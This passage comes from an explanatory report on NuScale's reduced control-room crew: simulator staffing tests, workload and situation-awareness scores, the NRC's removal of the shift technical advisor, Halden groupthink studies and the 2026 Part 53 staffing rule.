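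These are fair answers for a design approval, but "no important human actions" is still a provisional result. The analysis can also depend on people in less visible ways. In a reply to the NRC about floods inside the reactor building, NuScale explained that it had taken credit for flood-protection features and operator actions, which let it treat the floods as ordinary trips in which the systems that add water were unavailable. Those actions may be easy and there may be plenty of time for them, but someone still has to do them, possibly when several modules have tripped.

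### When operators do the wrong thing

Operators' mistakes could still harm a reactor that needs no help from them. A passive design has no cooling pump to switch off, which removes some chances to repeat the error at Three Mile Island, where the crew cut back the emergency water. But the crew still has controls and could in principle reopen a line that the automatic system had closed.

Passive cooling also makes one kind of mistake more likely. The water in a pressurized-water reactor contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps limit the chain reaction. When water in the core boils and the steam condenses in the containment, most of the boron stays behind, so the condensed water contains very little. If operators restored normal flow too quickly after the danger seemed to have passed, they could push a slug of that water into the core and restart the chain reaction.

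The best reply is again that operators have time. A crew that doesn't have to act for three days can leave the module alone, measure the boron, and wait for engineers to check the recovery plan. NuScale's emergency procedures also help, because operators respond to the readings on the displays and don't have to work out what caused the event. This makes a wrong diagnosis less dangerous, but operators depend more on the readings being correct. The 2021 conditions deal with the actions that people must take, and none requires an applicant to list the operator actions that could defeat passive cooling.

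The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards came closest to raising this concern. It supported the crew of three, but cautioned that operators might become over-confident in the computer system that runs the plant's displays and controls. It wanted training drills to include confusing partial failures of that system as well as its complete loss. A crew would notice if its screens went blank, but it may not notice one wrong reading among hundreds of correct ones, and could then step in when the reactor would have been safer left alone.

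## NuScale's simulator tests: twelve modules, six operators, then three

If a module cools itself, most of the crew's urgent work disappears, but someone at a twelve-module plant still has to run every module day to day, decide whether an event counts as an emergency and tell the authorities. The risk analysis for the twelve-module design also included two actions for people to perform. NuScale used a control room simulator to test whether a small crew could do all this. It tested crews of six in August 2016, then the control room as a whole, and then crews of three in May 2019.

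### Crews of six

NuScale assumed from the start that six licensed people would be enough, because passive safety, simple operation and a lot of automation would hold the workload down. Each crew in 2016 had a shift manager in overall charge, a control room supervisor who directed the work, a shift technical advisor and three reactor operators. Two crews each ran three scenarios. NuScale (2021) built them around the situations it expected to be hardest:

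- Several safety systems fail, and the operators must add water to a module to protect its core.
- A shared fault, such as a loss of outside power, upsets several modules at once.
- The digital systems that control the plant in normal operation fail on a large scale.

NuScale's designers did not think that the large-scale digital failure could credibly happen, but they kept it as a stand-in for many smaller failures.

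Both crews completed the required tasks in time. NRC staff watched one of the two weeks of testing. In one event, the power of a single module rose, and NRC staff saw the operators notice within seconds of the change appearing on their displays.

The choice of participants weakens this evidence. All of them had held licences at other nuclear plants and had worked at NuScale, for example analysing operators' tasks or running its test facility. This kept the training short, but it also meant that they knew the design better than a newly hired operator would.

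The next round, the integrated system validation, lasted seven weeks, and NRC staff attended two of them. It tested whether the displays, procedures and people worked together across a broad sample of normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. Participants first trained for 260 hours in the classroom and 120 hours on the simulator. NuScale logged some design problems, but the NRC staff saw none that led operators into a significant error. The staff took the results as further support for the crew of six.

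### Crews of three

These results led NuScale to test a crew of three instead of six. One person served as both shift manager and control room supervisor, and the other two were reactor operators. The crew had no shift technical advisor. One operator mainly monitored all twelve modules so that the others could concentrate on particular tasks.

NuScale again used two crews and three scenarios, and ran the six trials over three days. Each day, one crew did a scenario in the morning and the other did the same scenario in the afternoon, with only a short gap between them to limit the chance that the second crew would hear about it first.

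All six participants came from the crews of the integrated system validation. NuScale first picked three of its own employees who were available, then two outsiders who lived nearby, and then one more from a small remaining pool. NuScale says it did not consider their past performance. The group included people from commercial plants and the Navy, and people who had never operated a nuclear plant. None had worked on the control room's design, and NuScale did not show them the scenarios beforehand. This was a better sample than the one in 2016, but it was still a small convenience sample.

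Before the test, the participants had four hours of classroom refresher and 30 hours of simulator practice, on top of the earlier 380 hours. The refresher included a list of the operator actions with assumed time limits. This was fair, because operators at a real plant would also know the list, but the crews had those actions fresh in mind. Only three of the 20 events in the test scenarios had also come up in practice.

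NuScale built the scenarios by having a computer draw tasks at random from its list of high-workload tasks, then adding details and automation failures. The random draw made it harder for the company to choose events that suited a small crew, although the list came from NuScale's own analysis.

In the first scenario, reactor coolant leaked from a module and the crew had to inject water. The test team had arranged for the injection to fail, so the crew saw signs of damaged fuel even though they did the right things. The second scenario used a severe event from the risk analysis of low-power and shutdown conditions, with further faults on another module. In the third, a single event affected all twelve modules, and the procedures told the crew to shut them down by hand. The shutdowns took a great many steps but had no deadline.

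No scenario had several modules that each needed a risk-important action within a limited time. NuScale would answer that such an event is extremely unlikely, but that depends on the risk of shared faults, which the company has not quantified. NuScale first wrote that the workload in its scenarios "bounds" what operators would face. The NRC staff asked how it knew that, and NuScale changed the claim to "representative of the highest-workload conditions the operators might face". The new wording is easier to defend, but NuScale no longer claims that nothing harder could happen.

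### How NuScale scored the crews

A crew passed a trial if it finished the required tasks within set times. One task was to declare the right emergency level within 15 minutes of the start of the fault. NuScale's *Revised Staffing Plan Validation Test Report* (2020) explains that workload and situation awareness were only diagnostic measures. A poor score on either would have led the test team to question the crew and look further, but would not by itself have failed the trial.

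For workload, NuScale used the NASA Task Load Index at set points in each scenario. The operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the task went. In the original version, the operator also compares the six in pairs and says which of each pair mattered more. There are 15 pairs, and the number of times a scale wins becomes its weight. The two ways of combining the ratings are:

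$$W_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i \qquad\qquad W_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} r_i$$

Here r is the rating on each scale and w is its weight. NuScale used weights in 2016 and dropped them in 2019, and the NRC staff accept either method. The average scores for the crews of three were:

| Post | Average | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator 1 | 21 | 15 | 28 |
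| Reactor operator 2 | 13 | 10 | 15 |
| Supervisor and shift manager | 18 | 11 | 25 |

These scores are low for scenarios meant to overload people. The highest single score was 80, which the NRC staff noted was on the frustration scale. It came from a supervisor in the scenario where the injection could not succeed. Both supervisors said afterwards that the no-win situation had been very stressful.

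Averaging can hide a score like that. An operator who rated frustration at 80 and the other five scales at 10 would have an unweighted average of about 22, within the supervisors' normal range. The staff's explanation is still plausible, since anyone would be frustrated by a module that is losing its core whatever they do. The two operators had fairly low scores in the same scenario, so the crew as a whole had capacity to spare.

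The operators filled in a paper questionnaire on situation awareness at a set point during each scenario and again at the end. It covered the state of the plant, trends in important readings, the current emergency level, the crew's priorities and who was responsible for what. Scores ranged from 90 to 100 percent and averaged 97 percent. They stayed high when workload peaked, and the NRC staff gave weight to this.

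A percentage score has the weakness of treating every question as equally important. An operator at Three Mile Island could have answered correctly that the reactor had tripped, that the main feedwater had stopped and that an emergency pump had started, but been wrong about how much water was in the reactor, which was the answer that mattered. An average of 97 percent shows that the crews generally understood what was happening, but not that their wrong answers were harmless.

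By the pass/fail criteria, the crews completed every task in every trial except one administrative job, which had no time limit. Both crews had correctly put it aside to deal with an upset on a module. NuScale also recorded some minor errors, mostly in communication and paperwork, but saw nobody operate the wrong equipment.

The supervisor's workload looked the heaviest. The NRC staff saw on the recordings that in some trials the supervisor was heavily involved in phone calls while both operators were busy with the plant. NuScale had assumed that a separate person would handle communications, and it responded by writing that assumption into the plan. The fix is sensible, but it means the crew of three depends on a fourth person during an emergency.

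### The same scenarios with six people and with three

NuScale's most useful comparison came from a rehearsal. Before the formal test in 2019, it ran the three-person crews through the 2016 scenarios to check that they were ready. This gave it results for crews of both sizes on the same events, which the NRC's criteria for a staffing test do not demand. In one scenario the crew had to inject water into a module, and the risk analysis allowed 56 minutes for it:

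| Crew | People | Minutes taken | Share of the time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, crew 1 | 6 | 12 | 21% |
| 2016, crew 2 | 6 | 14 | 25% |
| 2019, crew 1 | 3 | 10 | 18% |
| 2019, crew 2 | 3 | 15 | 27% |

The pass mark was 75 percent of the time allowed, or 42 minutes. Situation awareness averaged 93 percent for both crew sizes, and average workload was similar. If three people had been struggling with work that suited six, some sign of it should have appeared in these measures.

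The crews in the table differed in more than size. The 2019 crews had more training than the 2016 crews, and NuScale had improved the displays between the tests, so either change could have made up for having fewer operators. The 2016 scenarios were also stored on a company drive, but NuScale thought the crews' behaviour made it clear that nobody had read them, and the NRC staff agreed that this was likely. The test lead was the only observer, and NuScale didn't count the rehearsal as part of the official validation.

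### What the NRC approved

The crews of six and three have different legal standing. The NRC staff accepted the crew of six when they reviewed the twelve-module design, and the Commission wrote it into Appendix G to 10 CFR Part 52, the rule that certified the design in January 2023. A plant that uses the certified design can run with three senior operators and three operators without an exemption from the ordinary staffing table.

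The basis for the crew of three is a topical report, which the NRC reviews once so that later applicants can rely on it. The NRC's staff approved the report in May 2021, subject to the conditions on the plant's design. A company that uses the certified design would need an exemption from Appendix G's crew of six. A company that uses only a standard design approval, such as the one for the US460, would need an exemption from 10 CFR 50.54(m). Either company would also need to be excused from training shift technical advisors.

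The approved crew is slightly better qualified than the tested one. Two of its three members must hold senior licences, so the supervisor can leave the control room while another senior operator stays. The plan also lets the crew fall below three for up to two hours after an unexpected absence, if the owner acts immediately to replace the missing operator. Today's plants have the same allowance, but NuScale did not test a crew of two.

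### What six clean trials can prove

Suppose that each trial is independent and that a crew has the same chance p of failing each one. The chance of six passes in a row is then (1 − p) to the sixth power. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which six passes would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^6 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/6} = 1 - 0.607 \approx 0.39$$

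Six trials without a failure are statistically compatible with a crew that fails in up to 39 percent of events like these. Adding the six rehearsal trials lowers this bound to 22 percent. But the same two crews ran all the trials, so the trials were not fully independent. If the outcome depended entirely on the quality of the crew, the sample size would be two and the bound would be 78 percent.

Showing a failure rate below 5 percent in this way would take 59 trials without a failure, and showing one below 1 percent would take 299. At NuScale's pace of two trials a day, 299 trials would take 150 days. Many more crews would have to be trained first, and no regulator asks for such testing.

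The NRC staff relied on several kinds of evidence in their evaluation, mostly with good reason, but did not estimate a failure rate. One kind was the margin by which crews met the time limit. The slowest crew took 15 of the 56 minutes allowed, so a crew would have to take nearly four times as long to miss the limit. This is much stronger evidence than a pass/fail count, which leaves out the margin.

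They also argued that the scenarios were harder than almost anything the crew would face, so crews that coped with them should cope with easier events. They relied on the design too, in which no design-basis event requires an operator to act. The crew's failure rate matters only when the crew has to act. If, hypothetically, a plant had an event that required an important operator action once in 100,000 years, even a 39 percent failure rate would lead to about four failures in a million years of operation.

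The tests were still worth running, because they could have exposed a badly overloaded crew. A three-person crew that failed half the time would have had less than a 2 percent chance of passing all six trials. But the tests would probably have missed a failure rate of one in ten, because a crew with that rate would pass all six about 53 percent of the time. The approval therefore depends much more on the passive design than on the simulator tests.

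The argument from margin also doesn't account for a crew that misunderstands the plant, which may do the wrong thing rather than do the right thing slowly. The operators at Three Mile Island acted quickly and did the wrong thing. The four times, all between 10 and 15 minutes, are good evidence of how long the injection takes once a crew sees the need for it, but very weak evidence of how often a crew would miss the need.

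### What the tests left out

The NRC staff noticed that no trial began with one of the three operators elsewhere on the site. NuScale argued that such a trial would mainly have tested whether the crew could call that person back, which it had tested in other ways. The trial would also have tested whether two people could work out what was happening and explain it to a third who arrived partway through, while alarms kept coming in.

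NuScale also ran the test itself. It wrote the scenarios, trained the crews, employed half of the participants, supplied the simulator and scored the results, and it had a commercial interest in passing. This is normal in nuclear licensing, where the applicant produces the evidence and the regulator checks it. As safeguards, NuScale kept the scenarios under exam security and added an observer who had no part in designing the control room. The NRC staff watched recordings of every trial and had the full results. The public version omits most details of the scenarios and many of the scores, so outside researchers can't judge how hard the scenarios were.

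Simulators are usually checked against the real plant, but no NuScale plant existed, so NuScale could check its simulator only against the design and its own calculations. This may not matter much for the crew's workload, since the screens and procedures were the real ones. But no scenario would have included unexpected physical behaviour that was missing from the model.

### Long quiet shifts

Every trial was busy, and the operators knew that something was about to go wrong. Most shifts at a real plant are uneventful. An operator might watch twelve steady modules for months and then face an unfamiliar alarm in the tenth hour of a night shift.

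The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is hard in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper that automation researchers still cite. Designers automate a process partly because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people to handle whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, and then have to take over in abnormal situations that need more skill than usual. They also need time to understand what the process is doing before they can make good decisions. People are poor at watching for rare faults, because their attention to a screen on which little happens falls off after about half an hour. Automatic alarms help, but someone has to notice if the alarms fail.

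Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators are the obvious way to provide it, but she pointed out that they can't reproduce faults nobody has thought of.

NuScale's test results suggest that its operators could have too little work. The second reactor operator's workload averaged 13 out of 100 in scenarios designed to be as demanding as possible, and would presumably be lower on an ordinary night. The NRC staff noted that in the 2016 test NuScale set a lower limit for acceptable workload as well as an upper one, which suggests the company knew that too little work could be a problem. The staff's argument that a crew that can handle hard events can handle easier ones doesn't apply to dull shifts, which are difficult in a different way.

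The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned about over-confidence in the plant's computer system. The more reliable the system is, the less reason operators have to doubt it and the less practice they get at noticing when it is wrong. NuScale included automation failures in its test scenarios, and operators who suspect an error can check the system against a second safety display with its own sensors. But operators expect trouble during a test, so the results are a poor guide to whether they would suspect an error in routine operation.

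NuScale has a strong reply to much of this. Bainbridge wrote about processes in which the person is the backup and has to take over within minutes. At a NuScale plant, the backup is the pool. If the passive systems work, a crew can take an hour to notice a trip without causing harm. This reply doesn't cover rare events that need an important action, or cases where an out-of-practice, over-confident crew intervenes and makes things worse, but these problems are narrower than the ones Bainbridge described.

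A test of a quiet shift would also be cheap compared with the rest of the programme. A crew could run the simulator through a twelve-hour night in which nothing happens until a subtle fault near the end. A few such nights would prove little statistically, but they would show whether the crew notices the fault. The owner of the first plant must test the finished control room before the plant operates, and that would be a good time to run them.

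### Control rooms that already run several reactors

No small modular reactor had operated in the United States, so NuScale studied the experience of other nuclear plants and of industries with similar ways of working. The NRC staff judged the study thorough. The closest real comparison is the CANDU stations in Ontario, Canada, which run four reactors from one control room. Pickering, the first, began operating in 1971, and Bruce and Darlington followed the same pattern. Digital computers have controlled the power of these reactors from the start, so operators have supervised several automated reactors from one room for more than fifty years.

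They have handled serious trouble in that time. A pressure tube at Pickering burst in 1983, and in 1994 a pipe break there led to the first use of emergency cooling water at a CANDU reactor. In both cases the crew brought the reactor under control without harm to the public. The blackout of August 2003 was a better test of a shared control room, because it cut Ontario's operating reactors off from the grid within minutes and crews had to handle several disrupted reactors at once. Some reactors shut down, and others stayed at reduced power until the grid could take their output again.

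In 1997 the owner, Ontario Hydro, laid up seven of its reactors after outside reviewers rated its nuclear operations only "minimally acceptable". The reviewers mainly faulted management and maintenance, so the layups are weak evidence about shared control rooms.

Canadian stations run four reactors from one control room, but this doesn't show that a few people could do it, because each reactor normally has its own certified operator at its panels and supervisors oversee the whole room. At a NuScale plant, one person would monitor twelve modules, three times as many reactors as a full Canadian control room team. Counting reactors exaggerates the difference, since a CANDU unit is far larger than a module and has more equipment to look after, but nobody in Canada has tried NuScale's proposed arrangement.

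Workers at US plants with two reactors have sometimes gone to the wrong one, a mistake that can't happen at a site with a single reactor. The NRC studied these wrong-unit errors as a general safety problem in the 1980s. Twelve identical modules create more chances for them. NuScale's displays link each alarm to the procedure for the right module, which should help, and no such errors occurred in the 2019 trials, which is mildly encouraging.

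China's HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong province, is closer to NuScale in design. Its two small gas-cooled reactor modules feed one turbine, and operators run both from one control room. In 2023 its engineers cut the power to the cooling systems with each module at 200 megawatts of heat, and both cooled down without emergency systems or operator action. That is good evidence that a small module can cool down on its own, although the HTR-PM relies on different physics from NuScale's. The HTR-PM provides less evidence about crews, because it entered commercial operation only in December 2023 and the American staffing table already covers two reactors in one control room.

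The evidence from real plants covers at most four reactors per control room, with about one operator for each. NuScale's design would let an owner go beyond four reactors gradually, because the first module can start before the others are finished. The crew of three could run two or four modules for a year or more before it had to watch six or twelve, and the owner could count how often the operators missed something. The NRC has not made crew size depend on such a record.

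## Dropping the independent engineer from the crew

When NuScale cut its crew from six people to three, it dropped the shift technical advisor, the engineer the NRC added to every shift after Three Mile Island. The advisor matters most to the third condition for a smaller crew, that something must catch a crew that is confident and wrong. NuScale could show on a simulator that three people finish their tasks in time. It's harder to show that they need no observer, because an observer helps mainly when the crew misreads the plant, and NuScale's test crews generally read it correctly.

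The NRC originally said the advisor post could end once supervisors and senior operators were better qualified and control rooms were better designed, but it never specified how much better. In 1993 its staff agreed that training and procedures had improved a great deal, but still thought plants needed advisors. In 2021 every operating power reactor in the United States still had an advisor on shift, with a technical degree or a professional engineer's licence. Some plants used a separate person, and others gave the job to one of the senior operators they already had to employ.

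During an abnormal event, the advisor mainly tracks the critical safety functions, such as core cooling, which are the few needed to protect the fuel and contain its radioactivity. At older plants this means checking several separate instruments for each function. The advisor also helps decide which procedure applies and whether the event counts as an emergency. The NRC's 1979 instructions barred anyone serving as advisor from working the controls or commanding the crew.

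### The staff's case for removal

The NRC staff asked whether a NuScale plant needed independent engineering advice on shift, and if so, whether something else could supply it. Their safety evaluation, which NuScale published with its staffing plan, starts with the displays. The plant's computer continuously checks the safety functions on every module. Operators can see the status of each function at a glance, and an alarm goes off when it changes. The display also links to the procedure for restoring the function.

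Software is better than a person at checking safety functions across many modules. Suppose each module had three safety functions and a person needed half a minute to check each one by hand. Checking twelve modules would take 18 minutes, so the first reading would be almost 18 minutes old by the end.

The staff also relied on NuScale's analysis, in which no event requires immediate operator action. A 1985 Commission policy statement defined accident assessment as "immediate actions needed to be taken while an event is in progress", so the staff concluded that the part of the policy on accident assessment did not apply to the design. That follows from the policy's wording, but it leaves out the most useful thing an engineer could have done at Three Mile Island, which was to tell the crew to stop cutting back the water.

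NuScale had assigned 32 tasks to the advisor in its six-person crew. Most were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor also had, such as evaluating the plant's condition during an upset, so the company treated them as redundant. It reassigned the rest to other crew members. On the test recordings, NRC staff saw a reactor operator carry out the safety function checks successfully.

This shows that three people can do the advisor's work. However, the oversight tasks were duplicated so that one person could notice if the other misjudged the plant's condition. NuScale answered that the second senior operator can check the supervisor's work. This operator has the same training as the supervisor, and the staff saw that he or she had time to help during the tests. But the second senior operator works at a reactor operator's station, with duties at the controls that the 1979 instructions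 kept away from the advisor. In a larger crew the shift manager could also advise the supervisor, but in a crew of three the shift manager is the supervisor.

The staff also decided that nobody on shift needed a technical degree. NuScale's operators would learn the engineering they needed in training, and they would have time to call engineers about anything the training didn't cover. The staff said that better training alone did not justify removing the advisor. Their argument about calling for help has a gap, because a crew that has misread the plant may not know it needs help.

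### What the Commission heard

In April 2021 the NRC's executive director for operations, Margaret Doane, explained the decision to the Commissioners in SECY-21-0039, *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (Doane 2021). She called the decision a "first-of-a-kind approach" to control room staffing, with implications for Commission policy. She did not ask the Commissioners for a decision, and according to a paper by Dennis Bley, a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, they did not object.

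Doane said that the finding applied only to NuScale, but that the staff expected other applicants to propose crews without an advisor. The staff would judge each proposal by similar criteria: the design of the plant and its displays, the staffing plan, the way the crew would work, and the results of tests and task analyses. She addressed independence, but again by pointing to the second senior operator.

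### Expertise, spare capacity and independence

An advisor can give a crew expertise, meaning a deeper understanding of how the reactor behaves, and spare capacity to take on tasks when the others are busy. An independent advisor can also form a separate view of the event and tell the crew that its own view is wrong.

Automation took over the monitoring, which replaced most of the spare capacity the engineer had provided. It also replaced some of the engineer's expertise, because the software points operators to the right procedure and prompts them to consider whether they have an emergency. Training and the time to call engineers make up for much of the rest.

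Automation did not replace the engineer's independence. NuScale's second safety display gives the crew independent readings, but someone still has to look at them and realise that they contradict the crew's view. If the main display wrongly shows that everything is fine, it will reinforce the crew's mistake.

The Halden Reactor Project, which also ran the early experiments on crew size, tested how operators respond to this kind of error. Bye (2020), in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators*, describes a computerised procedure system that marked each step with a green tick if the plant met the requirement and a red cross if it didn't. The participants, unlicensed operators at a training centre, noticed when the system wrongly showed a cross but not when it wrongly showed a tick. In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as its plant had trained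 it to do. The habit of checking can therefore protect a crew from false ticks, but Bye cites another study in which confirming steps in computerised procedures added to the supervisor's workload.

The value of an observer depends on how easily he or she adopts the crew's view. Suppose that a crew misreads one event in 100, and that an engineer working alone would misread the same event one time in ten. Let c be the chance that the engineer simply accepts the crew's account. The chance that both are wrong is:

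$$P = 0.01\,[\,c + (1-c)\times 0.1\,]$$

| Chance that the engineer accepts the crew's account | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 180 |
| 0.9 | about 1 in 110 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that an engineer who nearly always agrees with the crew adds almost nothing. NuScale could roughly estimate c for its second senior operator by counting how often two members of a crew gave the same wrong answer on its situation awareness questionnaires. The published averages don't include that count.

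### Bley's objection

The Committee published Bley's *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor* with its letter on NuScale's crew. Bley wrote that he was giving his own opinion and that he agreed with the Committee about NuScale. He thought the staff had dealt very well with education and workload but had not addressed independent observation or the second check of critical safety parameters.

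His view came partly from his time in the nuclear Navy, where he read many incident reports from other ships. Senior officers who watched without taking part often gave the operators hints that helped them end an event. When those officers took over, he wrote, "things often fell apart". He had seen similar patterns in commercial plants, where a newcomer to the control room occasionally asked a question that changed the crew's mind. His account is the testimony of an experienced observer, and it doesn't count how often an outsider was wrong or distracted the crew.

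Bley accepted NuScale's plan because a crew can easily trip a module and leave it to cool itself. NuScale trains operators to do this whenever a module becomes confusing or takes up too much attention, so they can concentrate on the others. The crew then doesn't need to understand the fault straight away. A crew should also be more willing to trip one module than a single large reactor, because the owner of a six-module plant loses only a sixth of the output.

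The weakness is that the crew has to notice that it is confused. The operators at Three Mile Island believed they understood the plant. Even so, a NuScale crew that misreads a module would usually have to take a further wrong action to endanger it. This is a good reason to accept a higher chance of misreading at NuScale than at a plant where the crew has to act within minutes.

### The Robinson fire

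Bley used a 2010 fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina to show how a trained crew can misread an event. An electrical fault spread through the plant's power system in a way he considered essentially impossible to diagnose in the first seconds. Many components failed, and seven problems that predated the fire affected the event and how the operators saw it.

The operators did not recognise that the reactor was cooling too quickly. They explained that they had practised a similar-looking event on the simulator, the loss of a reactor coolant pump at low power, which often ended with emergency water injection, so what they saw resembled what they expected. They also expected the wrong effect from resetting an electrical protection relay, because the plant's training department had taught them incorrectly.

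More training of the same kind would not have corrected these mistakes, because the training had helped to cause them. A test of whether the crew was large enough would probably have missed the problem. Someone with a different background who was not doing the work might have asked why the temperature was still falling.

But Robinson is weak evidence that an observer would have helped. Every US plant already had to have an advisor on shift, and an advisor trained at Robinson could have learned the same false lesson. Bley wrote that event reports can't prove that an independent person would have prevented a bad outcome. He used the reports to identify conditions that often appear in serious events, such as misleading instruments, several failures at once and similarity to a familiar scenario.

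An electrical fault would probably matter less at a NuScale plant, where loss of power starts the passive cooling. Learning the wrong lesson from a simulator could be a greater risk there, since the first operators will train on a simulation of a plant that has never run. When an owner applies to use the staffing plan, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards plans to check that the simulator accurately reproduces the control room readings of the finished plant.

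### Watching from another room

Halden's researchers had reason to suspect that an advisor who sits with the crew stops being independent. Bye reports that in a 2013 study with Swedish operators, the advisor helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crew's overall performance, plausibly because the supervisor gave him tasks like any other team member. The advisor seemed to have a better overview when he watched the crew on video from another room.

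The researchers then tested this directly and reported the study in December 2020 as HWR-1298. *An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators' Perception of Groupthink* (Kaarstad, Mc Donald and Odéen, 2024) describes the set-up. Five crews of licensed operators, who normally worked together at their home plants, each ran six complex scenarios. The advisor sat next to the supervisor, at a separate desk in the same room, or in another room. In every arrangement, he had the plant's readings and could see and hear the crew.

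The researchers, Kaarstad and colleagues, looked for groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's 1972 term for a group wanting agreement so much that it stops weighing the alternatives realistically. Bley reported that it appeared in both arrangements with the advisor in the control room, but not when he was in a separate room. The researchers say it occurred in all three arrangements, but most often in the two with the advisor in the control room. The difference may be because Bley used their 2020 report, which they revised in 2023. Their later account is safer to rely on, and they conclude that moving the advisor is probably not enough to prevent groupthink.

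Expert observers also judged that the advisor did his independent job better from the separate room, though the crews preferred him in the control room, where he could help. His location had no measurable effect on the crews' performance. According to Bley, the NRC staff dismissed the study as unimportant because the groupthink had caused no harm.

Bley replied that this was "a matter of luck" and compared it with the 1986 Challenger space shuttle accident. On earlier flights, hot gas had partly eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Managers and engineers argued that a safety margin remained because the seals had not failed completely. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the accident commission, answered that the seals had already failed to meet their design requirements.

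Bley is right that the lack of harm in this study proves little. The five crews made 30 runs, or ten for each arrangement if the researchers divided them evenly. If moving the advisor had halved the rate of serious errors from 20 percent of runs to 10 percent, the expected result would have been one error instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If one episode of groupthink in ten leads to a serious error, ten episodes would still pass without a serious error about 35 percent of the time.

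Other Halden studies give some reason to expect harm. Kaarstad and colleagues mention one in which the supervisor and advisor sat together and often became cut off from the rest of the crew, which seemed to hurt the crew's performance. In another, crews who stayed at their own workstations did significantly better than those who gathered around a single workstation. The researchers designed both studies to answer other questions, so they couldn't be sure the effects were real.

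The Halden results also weaken the case for keeping the advisor in the usual form. If supervisors treat the advisor as an extra operator, cutting the post mostly removes spare capacity, which NuScale's automation and low workload can replace. Plants that give the job to a senior operator have already lost much of the advisor's independence. Compared with those plants, NuScale is giving up a technical degree on shift and a formal duty to advise the supervisor. It would be giving up much more if the comparison were a plant where an engineer watches from another room, but the NRC has never required that arrangement.

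A small crew may also depend more on its leader. When Kaarstad and colleagues surveyed 22 licensed operators about the causes of groupthink, the operators most often chose a leader who isn't impartial, a lack of methodical procedures and high stress. In group interviews, one operator worried that blind trust in the leader could make it hard to disagree. A NuScale crew has methodical procedures and should have less stress, but its leader is both shift manager and supervisor and directs the only other senior operator.

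### A possible precedent

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed in May 2021 that NuScale could operate without a separate advisor. It called the change a major departure from decades of regulatory practice that "could represent a strong precedent". It also recommended adding independent engineering expertise to the minimum crew during the first plant's startup and rise to full power, until the operators gain experience with several modules.

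This was sensible advice, because during start-up the operators will have the least experience and the simulator's errors will first show up. An owner who adds modules one at a time would need to keep the extra engineers beyond the first start-up. The cost would be modest, since filling one post across five shift rotations takes about five people, or about 1 percent of the 420 staff that a NuScale engineer once estimated for a 600-megawatt plant.

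The NRC staff issued their final approval five days after the Committee's letter. Their conditions for using the crew of three don't include the extra engineers, so an owner wouldn't have to follow the Committee's advice. The Committee expects to review any application that uses the plan, and could raise the matter again then.

Bley wanted the precedent to be narrow. He thought that independent observation remained valuable at plants without NuScale's displays, operator education, and simple way of tripping a troublesome module and leaving it alone. The observer could be an engineer in the plant's technical support centre, the room from which specialists assist the crew in an emergency, and would not need the title of advisor. The Halden results give this idea some support, because the advisor stayed more independent when he worked from another room.

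The criteria that Doane listed for later applicants don't require them to show how a crew would discover that it had misread the plant. An applicant could reassign the advisor's tasks, show that workload is low and meet the time limits in a simulator, as NuScale did. If its reactors needed prompt operator action, the same evidence would be much weaker support for dropping the advisor, because a crew that misread the plant would not have three days to find out, as NuScale's would.

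## The 2026 rule that sets crew size by analysis

Any company that builds a NuScale plant must still ask for an exemption to run it with three operators, and until this year other developers who wanted smaller crews had to do the same. A new NRC rule, 10 CFR Part 53, makes such requests unnecessary for developers who apply under it. The NRC announced the final version in March 2026, more than a year ahead of the deadline in a 2019 law, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 29 April (NRC, 2026). Part 53 is optional, so a developer can still apply under the older Parts 50 and 52 and either meet the staffing table or seek an exemption.

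### A staffing plan in place of a table

Applicants under Part 53 propose their own crew sizes, because the rule has no table of them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026), an applicant does this in a staffing plan, which the NRC approves as part of the operating licence. For most plants, the plan must describe how the proposed numbers, positions and qualifications of operators will be enough to maintain the plant's safety functions in every mode of operation, and human factors analyses must support the description. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) requires the owner to keep the approved crew until the owner has permanently removed the fuel from the reactor.

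Under Part 53, these plants are interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities. A plant whose design passes a stricter test is a self-reliant-mitigation facility, and its operators face lighter rules.

Reviewers judge the plans with interim guidance that adapts NUREG-1791. Under Part 53, they no longer have to decide whether a small crew is as safe as the crew in the table, only whether it is good enough for its own plant. This avoids an awkward comparison, but outsiders can no longer check a crew against a set number by counting operators.

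New York State objected to losing that number. According to the NRC's (2026) replies to public comments on the draft rule, the state complained that plant-specific plans are ambiguous and would make it harder for states and the public to understand a plant's licence terms or petition the NRC to enforce them. The NRC answered that each approved plan would be public and that applicants would organise the information in similar ways. This gives the public access to the plans, but a reader who wants to know whether a crew is big enough will now have to follow the plant's own analysis.

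Industry commenters mostly wanted the plans to contain less. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected to a draft requirement to state how many people would inspect and maintain equipment, and the NRC removed that requirement. The plan still has to explain how the plant will cover maintenance, radiation protection, firefighting and similar work. Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies wanted to add a single manager with authority over everything that happens on a shift, because he thought poor management had contributed to the early nuclear accidents. The NRC called this overly restrictive. Part 53 requires senior operators to supervise the other operators at an interaction-dependent plant, but it doesn't require a separate shift manager.

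The rule is stricter about what the crew must be able to see. Instruments must show directly whether a relief valve is open or closed, and the NRC's examples of required readings include levels associated with cooling. The crew at Three Mile Island lacked reliable information on both.

### Why the NRC thought some plants need their operators less

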